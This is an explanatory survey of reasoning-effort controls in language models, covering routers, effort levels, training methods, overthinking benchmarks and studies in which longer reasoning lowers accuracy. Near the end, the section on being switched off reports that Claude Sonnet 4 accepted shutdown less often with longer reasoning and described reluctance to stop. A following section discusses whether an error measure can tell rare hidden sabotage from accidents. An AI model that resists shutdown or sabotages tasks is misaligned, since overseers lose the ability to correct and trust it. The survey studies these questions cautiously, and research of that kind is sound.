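The best-known router was part of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had previously offered separate models for quick answers and for reasoning. According to *The Thinking Dial*, an article from February 2026, the new router decided automatically which of the two a request needed. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been down for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users who saw the poor answers had no way to tell that the router was at fault rather than the models.

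OpenAI added a control for thinking time to ChatGPT that September, and in December it gave developers five levels of reasoning in GPT-5.2. Raschka wrote in July 2026 that he could no longer find the automatic mode in the interface. He thinks OpenAI removed it because it was "probably more miss than hit", but he still expects routers to return in some form that users can override.

A router must decide before work on the problem begins, whereas a stopping rule can use the results so far. For example, a system that takes a majority vote among ten sampled answers can stop once six agree, because the remaining answers cannot change the result.

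Stopping after the first three answers agree saves more computation but can change the result. Suppose each sample is right 80 per cent of the time and all wrong samples give the same answer. The first three agree in 52 per cent of cases, and when they agree, they are right 98 per cent of the time. If each sample is right only 20 per cent of the time, the first three agree just as often, but when they agree, they are wrong 98 per cent of the time. Agreement shows that the model is consistent, which is useful only if it is usually right on that kind of question. Stopping rules based on a model's confidence, like those of Wang and colleagues, have a similar weakness.

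### Effort settings in current products

Anthropic leaves most of the decision to its Claude models. Its documentation page *Steering thinking* describes adaptive thinking, in which Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much. Some replies in a conversation can therefore have a reasoning trace while others have none. Claude can also think between tool calls, for example to consider an error message before it edits a file.

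Developers influence these decisions with an effort setting. The table gives Anthropic's description of each level and the advice in OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026.

| Level | Claude | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| none | No such level | For the fastest responses |
| low | Thinks as little as possible and skips simple tasks | For work where delay matters |
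| medium | Thinks moderately and may skip simple questions | Default; a balanced starting point |
| high | Default; almost always thinks, and deeply on complex tasks | When more reasoning measurably improves quality |
| xhigh | Always thinks deeply, with extended exploration | When more reasoning measurably improves quality |
| max | Always thinks, with no constraint on depth | For the hardest work, where quality comes first |

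Two companies may use the same effort label for different amounts of thinking, and their defaults differ. At every effort level, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder about complex ones, according to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's documentation for the earlier GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 has a separate "pro" mode that does more work before returning one answer, and developers can combine it with any effort level.

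Google has similar controls. *The Thinking Dial* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had low, medium and high thinking levels, and that the high level worked like a lighter version of Deep Think, Google's specialized reasoning mode.

Anthropic used to offer more exact control. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet let developers set a thinking budget in tokens. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts such a budget, though developers can still cap a response's total length. The effort setting guides the model without fixing an amount of thinking, so Claude may still think at low effort if a problem is hard enough.

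At lower effort settings, Claude also tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations in one call, and act without first explaining what it will do. At higher effort, it may make more calls and describe its plan before it starts. A company that lowers the effort to save money on the payroll repair may therefore lose the explanation that would have let an administrator object before Claude edited the file.

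Ordinary instructions also influence how much a model thinks. A developer can add "Please think hard before responding" to a message, or tell Claude to answer without deliberating. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and advises developers to measure it on their own tasks.

### How developers train effort levels

An effort setting can be as simple as a line of text in the model's prompt. In gpt-oss, the models OpenAI released for anyone to run, the line is "Reasoning: low" or the same with another level, as the software developer Armin Ronacher described in August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, its effort value also becomes part of the prompt. Such a line controls effort reliably only if the model has learned in training how to respond to it.

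Several developers have published at least part of their method. Raschka summarizes their technical reports:

| Model | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Inkling | Each training request states an effort level, and a lower level brings a higher penalty per token |
| DeepSeek V4 | Separate models learn different modes, each with its own length penalty and maximum length, and one final model learns from all of them |
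| Kimi K3 | Nine specialist models cover three levels of effort in each of three fields, and one final model learns from all of them |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | The model first imitates medium-effort traces from gpt-oss, then practises this mode in about 2.5 per cent of its reinforcement-learning requests |

Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines, sets the effort level with a number instead of a word. *Thinking effort* gives the range as 0 up to but not including 1, with a default of 0.9. The developers have not published the exact reward, but Raschka suggests it was probably something like correctness minus a penalty per token that depends on the effort level.

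When Kimi K3 is trained on simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct answer within the token budget scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and any answer that exceeds the budget scores −1. The model therefore does better by guessing just before the limit than by going over it to finish a correct solution. This teaches it to keep to its budget, but it could also teach it to present a guess as an answer when it runs short of tokens.

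Training under a strict budget can also make a model worse at using extra tokens. The developers of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model, found that a fixed budget could teach a model to write short solutions that didn't improve when it was given more tokens. They therefore alternated between training with and without a budget, and applied the budget to a problem only once the model could solve it reliably. In a test on another Kimi model, this method cut token use by 25 to 30 per cent with little change in scores.

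OpenAI has not published how it trained the effort levels of gpt-oss or GPT-5.6. Raschka suspects it combined two methods: reinforcement learning with a different length penalty for each level, and examples that pair each level with a trace of the desired length. He also presumes the ChatGPT menu only changes a line in the model's instructions. Ronacher thinks the effort value is called "juice" in OpenAI's closed models, because most of them will answer when asked how much juice they have. Anthropic's two pages describe what its levels do but not how it trained them.

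He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed that researchers outside OpenAI can reproduce settings like those of gpt-oss with a published method. Their medium mode used half as many tokens as their high mode and lost less than 10 per cent in performance. The result shows that training can produce such levels, which makes Raschka's account more plausible, but OpenAI may have used a different method.

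## Whether models spend their thinking where it helps

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning even though the benefit doesn't justify the extra compute. It underthinks when it stops, or drops an approach, even though continuing would have justified the extra compute. Both definitions depend on the value of the computation, so a long trace isn't overthinking if the problem needed it.

The definitions concern a step's expected value before the model takes it, but researchers can usually observe only what the step achieved. Suppose a check uses compute valued at 0.01 and has a 5 per cent chance of catching an error that would lose 1. The model should run the check, because its net value is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. But in 19 cases out of 20 the check changes nothing, and would look like wasted tokens to someone reading the trace. One redundant check is therefore weak evidence of overthinking.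 It is much better evidence if a model's checks hardly ever change its answers over many problems.

### Repeated solutions and abandoned ones

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that early reasoning models often worked out an answer to the same problem several times in one response. QwQ-32B-Preview produced two to four solutions in 76 to 80 per cent of its responses, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59 to 63 per cent. One QwQ response contained 13. The extra solutions added little to accuracy, and the models tended to write more of them on easier test sets. A model that weighed the value of computation would do the opposite, because a second solution is least useful when the first is almost always right.

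*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes underthinking in the same two models. On hard mathematics problems, they often switched approaches, with a word such as "alternatively", before following a promising one far enough. They switched more often in responses that ended in a wrong answer. But they also switched more on harder problems, where errors are more common, so the pattern alone does not prove that switching caused the errors.

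A reasoning trace can be too long even when the model abandons each approach too early. A model that tries ten approaches for 1,000 tokens each uses as much computation as one that pursues a single approach for 10,000, but all ten attempts fail if the solution takes 3,000 tokens of work on one approach. A penalty on length would shorten such a trace without making the model pursue any approach further.

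*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests for overthinking and underthinking together. Llama-3.3-70B, which uses no thinking tokens, gets 92.8 per cent right on the overthinking questions but only 8.8 per cent on the underthinking ones. Its combined score is 16.1, so a model can't do well by keeping its thinking short on every question.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defined overthinking as the use of thought tokens that bring little or no gain, and extended its study beyond mathematics and science. The problem has persisted in later models. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing in September 2026 that effort "can be miscalibrated in either direction". A model at too high a setting keeps deliberating after it has run out of evidence, which uses more compute and can make the answer worse. Saxton ran one model 18 times on two small tasks at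 low, medium and high effort. Every run got full marks, and high effort took about a third to a half longer than low. Eighteen runs are too few to show how often extra effort is wasted, and both tasks were easy for the model.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions leave out a fact needed to answer them. For example, if Anna bought pens at 2 euros each, nobody can work out what she paid without knowing how many she bought. A model needs a few tokens to notice the gap. More reasoning can't supply the number, so the model should then ask for it. The title of a 2025 paper by Fan, Li, Sun and Zhou states that a missing premise "exacerbates overthinking". An attacker could also use such questions to waste a model's computation.

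*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested whether models recognize unanswerable questions before starting work. It mixed such questions into sets of graduate-level science questions and asked ten models, with and without extended reasoning, which ones they would attempt. On average, the models left out 26 per cent of the unanswerable questions without extended reasoning and 47 per cent with it, which is still less than half. All ten also became better at telling answerable and unanswerable questions apart, so they weren't simply leaving out more of everything. In a smaller test, when every question in a set was unanswerable, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B assigned tokens to nearly all of them.

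By contrast, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test in which training models to reason made them decline to answer about 24 per cent less often on average. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compares two modes of the same model when it sorts questions. AbstentionBench compares models before and after reasoning training when they have to respond to a question. A model might notice that a number is missing when it plans and still invent one when it answers.

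### Exams with a shared budget

Most tests give a model one problem at a time, so tokens wasted on one problem do not lower its score on the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with one token budget for the whole exam. The model saw every question and its point value at the start, and it could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. It wrote a single reasoning trace, then gave its answers in a separate step that did not count against the budget.

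The study tested seven models: five open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. It used 50 exams of each length, reusing the same questions with different orders and point values. It estimated the effort on each question by splitting the trace wherever the model named a question. A question counted as covered if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or worked on it in at least two separate passages.

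The table gives the averages. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect link in the same or the opposite direction. The figures for position and difficulty each control for the other.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of effort with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of effort with points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
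| Correlation of working order with position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Questions covered, five open models | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Questions covered, DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 64% | 45% | 23% |
| Questions covered, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 64% | 48% | 29% |

The models mostly answered questions in the order they appeared and used fewer tokens on later ones, especially in long exams. They used more tokens on harder questions, but this link weakened as exams got longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they start a question and do not plan for it. A model that had decided in advance to give hard questions more tokens would have kept doing so when the budget became tight.

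Point values had almost no effect, although the model could read them without solving any questions. Each question in these exams was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, with an average of 8. A model that can cover only 8 of 20 questions could choose the 8 most valuable, which would average about 12 points each. If it were equally likely to solve any question, it would score about 50% more than a model that took the first 8.

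Fan and colleagues also had each model attempt every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They used the results to calculate how many points per token each question offered that model, with wrong answers scoring zero. In one set of ten-question exams, 59 per cent of the questions a model worked on were among those offering the most points per token, which is what chance would give. 76 per cent were among the earliest on the page. The models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed with the larger allowance. One failure doesn't prove that a model can never solve a question, but it suggests that much of this effort was unlikely to succeed.

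Answering exam questions in order lowers a model's score most when the early questions are hard and worth few points. Fan and colleagues gave easier questions more points, then compared exams that began with the hardest questions with exams that began with the easiest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, the strongest models in the study, scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hard questions came first. The tendency to answer in order varies between models, however. Most of the open models lost little or nothing, and Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards through the hard-first exams, scoring 40.7 per cent on them compared with 38.7 per cent on the easy-first ones.

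With advice to plan, the open models spread their tokens over more questions but did not favour the valuable ones. When the instructions added that questions differed in difficulty and that the model should plan its token use, the open models covered 54 per cent of a 20-question exam, up from 40 per cent. However, the correlation between the order in which they worked and the order of the questions on the page only fell from 0.64 to 0.60, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. DeepSeek-V4 Pro kept closer to the page order than it had without the advice and covered slightly fewer questions.

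A simple alternative is to divide the budget equally and have the model solve each question separately. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they managed the shared budget themselves. With 10, the two methods scored almost the same. With 20, all seven models scored lower with the shared budget, by 5.0 points on average. Part of this difference may come from the distraction of having 20 questions in one prompt.

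Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. In a smaller test with short Python programs, four models worked through the questions almost exactly in page order, with a correlation of 0.99, and the effort they spent on a question was again almost unrelated to its points. They covered only 21 to 23 per cent of each 20-question exam, but no allocation could have covered much more, because the budget was only about three times what a typical question needed. The division of the trace into questions is also approximate, since a model can name one question and then think about another.

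### Planning before starting

In these exams, a model had to divide its budget while solving the questions, so it could have made a good plan and failed to follow it. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested the plan separately. Their 20 models, ten of them in two modes, first attempted every problem once. The problems covered mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge, and each was worth one point. Each model then received sets of about 30 problems, with a budget of half the tokens it had used on them. It had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each.

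Al Nazi and Roy Dipta calculated each plan's score from the recorded attempts in two ways. With advisory allocations, they ignored the model's token estimates and went down its list until the budget ran out. With binding allocations, they deducted each estimate in full and counted a problem as solved only if the estimate covered the tokens recorded for it. They then put the score on a scale:

efficiency = (plan's score − random order's score) ÷ (best possible score − random order's score)

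Suppose the best possible plan would solve 18 problems and a random order would solve 8. A plan that solves 9 has an efficiency of 0.1. If its estimates become binding and it solves only 2, its efficiency is −0.6. The actual averages were 0.10 and −0.60. The random order uses no estimates in either case, so the negative figure measures the damage from bad estimates and doesn't show that guessing the estimates would have worked better.

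Replacing the models' estimates recovered much of the loss. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each model's choice and order of problems but divided the budget equally among the chosen problems. This closed 57 per cent of the gap between advisory and binding scores. Using the recorded token counts plus 20 per cent instead closed 89 per cent. An equal split therefore worked better than the models' estimates of their own token use.

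Recognizing impossible problems was only part of the difficulty. When ten configurations planned for sets containing only problems they had already solved, binding efficiency was still negative in 66 of 71 sets. These scores may be too harsh, because a model that knows it has fewer tokens might find a shorter solution instead of failing. Neither this test nor the shared-budget exams included the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

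### Training models to skip

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether a problem was worth attempting. Each exam contained an easy, a medium and a very hard mathematics problem, which the model had to answer in order without going back. It either skipped each problem or first predicted whether a solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512.

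Zhao and colleagues trained the model in two stages. It first learned from examples with suitable predictions, including problems it had failed repeatedly, which they marked as ones to skip. It then practised whole exams by reinforcement learning, with a budget of 1,024 tokens. It earned a point for a problem only if it answered correctly and had predicted the right range of tokens. The table gives average scores out of 3 with a tighter budget of 512 tokens.

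| Model | Easiest problem first | Harder problems first |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| The same model after training | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.53 | 0.49 |

The trained model scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 when easy problems came first, but almost twice as high when harder problems did. Before training, the model lost 73 per cent of its score when the harder problems came first, compared with 14 per cent after training. Its accuracy on the last problem of these exams rose from 2 to 43 per cent, mainly because it still had tokens left when it got there. Some of the improvement did not come from rationing tokens better, since training also nearly doubled the model's score when easy problems came first.

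Training can therefore stop a model from spending its whole budget on whatever comes first, at least for a small model on short exams. The improvement carried over to exams with four and five problems. But Zhao and colleagues gave the same reward for every correct answer with a correct prediction, so they did not train the model to consider how many points a problem was worth. They later rescored its answers with 3 points for the hardest problem, 2 for the medium one and 1 for the easiest, and it still did much better than the original model. The model did not know these point values when it answered, so the rescoring cannot show whether it would have changed its priorities.

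### Why confidence is a poor reason to stop

A stopping rule based on confidence can stop a model too early or too late. A model that is 95 per cent sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop when one more test would have corrected it. Another model may be equally unsure about two dates for an obscure battle and keep reasoning to no effect, because it needs to look the date up.

Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026), in *AERA*, measured how often this matters. They drew up to 128 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter model and used agreement among the answers as one sign of confidence. On 198 graduate-level science questions, they recorded the system's chosen answer after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, which gave 792 steps from one sample count to the next.

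| Answer before the extra samples | Answer after them | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 486 |
| Wrong | Right | 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 |
| Right | Right | 250 |

Taking more samples corrected the answer in 8 per cent of the steps that started with a wrong one, and made it wrong in 5 per cent of the steps that started with a right one. The share of samples that agreed on the leading answer did not reliably distinguish these two kinds of change. It rose in 6 of the 14 steps where a right answer became wrong, and fell in 4 of the 42 where a wrong answer was corrected.

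Wang, Tsang and Qian therefore trained a small network, AERA, to predict whether a wrong answer would become right with more samples. Its 55 inputs include how much the answers agree and how they have changed so far. The system draws more samples only if the predicted chance is high enough. On 300 new grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 92.61 per cent and used 96 per cent fewer tokens than drawing 128 samples, which scored 93.01 per cent. But always stopping after four samples scored 92.47 per cent. These problems were so easy that almost any early stopping rule would have saved nearly as many tokens.

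The results are mixed on the science questions, which are a better test. At one setting, AERA scored 38.4 per cent with 34 samples per question, compared with 37.8 per cent for a fixed 32 samples and 39.0 per cent for a rule based on agreement, which used 82. AERA scored 69 per cent, against 37 for the agreement rule, on 16 questions where a right answer turned wrong at some point, but Wang, Tsang and Qian picked out those questions in hindsight. When they chose each method's setting using separate questions, the agreement rule did better on the science test overall. They have good evidence that confidence can mislead, but much weaker evidence that AERA is a better general rule.

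### Stakes are not difficulty

The value of a check depends on both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, but the training rewards described in the previous section don't account for the harm. Suppose a model is considering a check on each of two tasks, and each check uses compute worth 1 unit.

| Task | Chance of an error | Loss from an error | Share of errors the check catches | Value of the check |
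|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old payroll records | 1% | 1,000 | 50% | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Solving a puzzle for the staff newsletter | 40% | 2 | 25% | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 |

A model that decides how much to think by how hard a task looks can think least about the tasks where an error would do the most harm. Given a deletion that looks easy and a puzzle that looks hard, it will work on the puzzle and leave the deletion unchecked, when it should do the opposite.

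The available tests address this question only indirectly. Fan and colleagues varied the reward for a right answer, but a wrong answer scored zero, the same as a blank. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta made every problem worth one point so that the points would not reveal its difficulty. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, in which models decided whether to accept contracts that carried penalties for failure. That experiment varies what the model stands to lose, but it tests which tasks models take on, not how long they think about them.

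Still, the exam results give some reason for concern, because a model that ignores point values printed beside each question may also overlook harm that it has to infer from a request. But exams are an unusual setting, and a model might well check its work more carefully when a user says that the payroll records are live. A direct test would give the model the same edit on a disposable copy and on live records, and compare how many tokens and checks it used.

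Training a model to ration its tokens could even make matters worse. In a multiple-choice version of their experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared exams that began with the hard question and exams that began with the easy one. When the hard question came first, a partly trained model cut short its reasoning on that question. Its accuracy there was 4.4 percentage points lower, while its accuracy on the easy and medium questions was 23.0 and 19.3 points higher. This is a good trade if all three questions matter equally, but a loss if the hard question matters more than about ten times as much as each of the others.

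Wang, Tsang and Qian recommend that high-stakes systems keep a minimum budget and be able to escalate difficult cases. A minimum that depends on the action would address the payroll example more directly. The company could require a test on a copy before any deletion, even when the task looks easy and the model is confident.

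## How behaviour and cost vary with effort

A model's behaviour and cost are harder to predict when the model chooses its own effort. The company that runs the product can change the default setting, and extra reasoning can change the answer as well as the price. Two runs of the same request can differ even with identical settings.

### A changed default in Claude Code

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its programming agent, with effort set to high by default. The model occasionally thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

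In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort led to only slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. But a small average loss can be large for some users. Suppose medium effort lowers the success rate from 95 to 80 per cent on a tenth of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average falls by only 1.5 points, but a programmer who works only on the affected tasks sees four times as many failures.

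Users could switch back to high effort. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product and later added a startup notice and an effort selector, but most users stayed at medium.

Two other faults affected Claude Code that spring, and neither involved the effort setting. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it at every later turn as well. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which it withdrew four days later after one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop.

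The bug and the medium default overlapped for 12 days, so either could have caused the complaints from that period. Complaints from earlier in March are better evidence about effort, but Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the problems.

The episode is good evidence that the default effort setting matters and that a company's tests can miss problems its users notice. It is not evidence that lower effort makes Claude more dangerous, because Anthropic measured intelligence and delay, and users complained about quality. Testing for safety would require giving Claude the same tasks at both settings and counting harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong file. The result could go either way, because at lower effort Claude tends to explain less before it acts but also makes fewer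 tool calls.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Anthropic also writes that longer thinking generally gives better output. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find exceptions and tested nine models on them: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ 32B.

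The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning, using a token budget and phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the effort setting instead. In the natural set-up, they mentioned no budget. They had each model answer every question five times, then compared its answers that had shorter reasoning with those that had longer reasoning.

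| Task | What makes it hard | Result with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects | Irrelevant mathematics or Python code in the question | In the controlled set-up, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100 per cent to 85–90 with mathematics and to about 80 with code |
| Predicting a student's grade | Details that are poor guides to grades | Opus 4 relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse |
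| Logic puzzles | Many linked clues, some of them irrelevant | Mixed in the controlled set-up; in the natural one, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse |

One counting question gives you an apple and an orange, adds some statements about probability, and then asks how many fruits you have. The models almost always answered two when they did little or no reasoning. With more reasoning, the Claude models tried to use every detail in the question and sometimes switched from the right answer to a wrong one. o3 resisted the mathematical distractions, and when the distraction was code, it did better with longer reasoning in the controlled set-up.

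o3 had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one that gives the odds of a shared birthday among the people in a room and then asks how many rooms there are. The model often applied the complicated solution to the famous puzzle. Adding irrelevant sentences improved its accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

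In the grades task, a few examples of other students and their grades largely fixed the problem. Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, and they list as a limitation that most of their tasks are artificial. Their results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Accuracy often fell more steeply in the natural set-up. With five distractions in the counting task, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest. This did not happen when Gema and colleagues set the budget. But the natural results are weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model that makes a mistake may write more as it tries to correct it. Its longest answers will then often be wrong, even if stopping it earlier would not have helped.

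Differences in difficulty also complicate comparisons between problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was less accurate on problems where it wrote more. The model reconsidered its answer in 71 per cent of its long responses, with a phrase such as "wait" or "I made a mistake", and these responses were less accurate than the other long ones. The paper treats this as evidence of overthinking, but a model would also write more, reconsider more and fail more on harder problems.

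### Later tests of thinking

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) comes closest to repeating the experiment, and also ranks five answers to each question by length. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two of four tests and more accurate on the other two. With the most harmful kind of distraction, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model. This supports the finding about irrelevant material, though the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

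Tests of newer models mostly compare thinking with no thinking. *BrainBench* (2026) tests models on commonsense questions, and *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tests them on sorting astronomical observations into five classes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, and its models include Claude Opus 4, which Gema and colleagues had also tested.

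| Test | Model | Change in accuracy with thinking, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Law-school admission test | Claude Opus 4 | +2.5 |
| Law-school admission test | GPT-5 | +3.4 |
| *BrainBench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.0 |
| *BrainBench* | GPT-5.4 | +3.3 |
| *AstroAlertBench* | Claude Opus 4.7 | +11.7 |

On the law-school test, thinking led Opus 4 to answer 33 questions correctly that it otherwise missed, and to miss 7 that it otherwise got right. Thinking therefore helps this model on an ordinary exam, even though it hurts on questions designed to distract. Thinking can also raise a model's average score while lowering its score on some types of question. On *BrainBench*, it raised Opus 4.6's score by 33 points on questions about social intent but lowered it by 20 points on a category of trick questions about the scope of a phrase.

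The effect also depends on the model. In *AstroAlertBench*, thinking helped the largest of three Qwen3.5 models, made no clear difference to the middle one, and made the smallest worse. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested how well models ignore stray instructions in the material they read. Thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, but it helped three Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

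None of these comparisons covers the difference between medium and maximum effort, which is the choice that most products now offer. A developer has to measure that difference on the intended task.

### Statements about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of safety-related questions to test whether longer reasoning changes what models say about themselves. One set, called Survival Instinct, includes a message telling the model that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it. The model has to choose whether or not it is okay with that.

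As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72 to 76 per cent, and stayed at about 71 or 72 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about being switched off, but with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens it often described a reluctance to stop working with people.

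Gema and colleagues are cautious about this result. Sonnet 4's responses often included doubts about whether its preference was real or simulated, and trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. The researchers chose to analyse Survival Instinct because its trends were clear. With 15 sets of questions and nine models, a few clear trends could appear by chance, although a drop of 13 points is large.

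The questions also measure what a model says about a hypothetical case, which may not match whether it would stop when told to. The result is a reason to repeat such questions at several reasoning lengths, but it does not show that more thinking makes a model harder to switch off.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Some models make the same mistake every time they attempt a task, and others make a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

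error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance (variance ÷ error).

For software repairs, they used unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to three models that each repair the payroll program ten times, with two tests checking each repair.

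| Results over ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes one test and always fails the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test five times | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test nine times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The first two models fail equally often. An administrator who knows the first model can predict which part of its next repair will need fixing, but can't do this with the second. The third model's errors are the most incoherent, but it is also the most accurate model, so high incoherence does not mean that a model fails often.

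Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included graduate-level science, software repairs and safety questions like those Gema and colleagues had used. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Sonnet 4 answered an open-ended question about being disconnected, its response was different in nearly every run. A single answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference.

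Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs into a longer and a shorter half. Errors in the longer half were clearly more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, made the models more accurate on the science questions and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to backtrack and correct its errors, but they could not confirm this because the companies do not publish how their budgets work.

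An unusually long run is therefore a warning sign, but a higher effort setting is not. If the payroll model normally uses 10,000 tokens and has now used 40,000, the administrator has reason to suspect that a second run would produce a different repair, and could start one to compare. Lowering the effort setting would probably not make the repairs more consistent, and might make them worse.

Averaging several answers is a more dependable way to reduce scatter. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that the variance of the average was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter. Bias stayed the same, because averaging cannot correct an error that every answer shares. A system can average several estimates of a salary, but the method is of little use for actions such as deletions, which can't be averaged.

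### Objections to the measure

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their definition of incoherence differs from the everyday meaning. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent, but he saw no reason to conclude that it would not pursue harmful goals. He also argued that most of the experiments did not show larger models becoming more incoherent, though he did not dispute the results about the length of reasoning.

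One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, replied that such a model would be safer because any unintended goal would differ from run to run. He accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it. He called the relationship with model size complex and the relationship with length "extremely robust".

The unit-test formula supports part of RobertM's criticism. Suppose a model deletes the old payroll records in 1 run out of 100, in the same way each time. A test for this has an error of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0099, so its error-incoherence is 0.99. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach the same unwanted outcome. That is true if it does so in most runs of the same task, but the measure cannot distinguish sabotage from an accident if the model acts on its hidden goal only rarely and at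 random.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, questions the comparison of longer and shorter runs. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, whichever model writes it. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This is a serious objection to any claim about why errors become less consistent. It matters less to an administrator who only wants to know when a result might not be repeatable, because a correlation is enough for that.

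### How much token use varies

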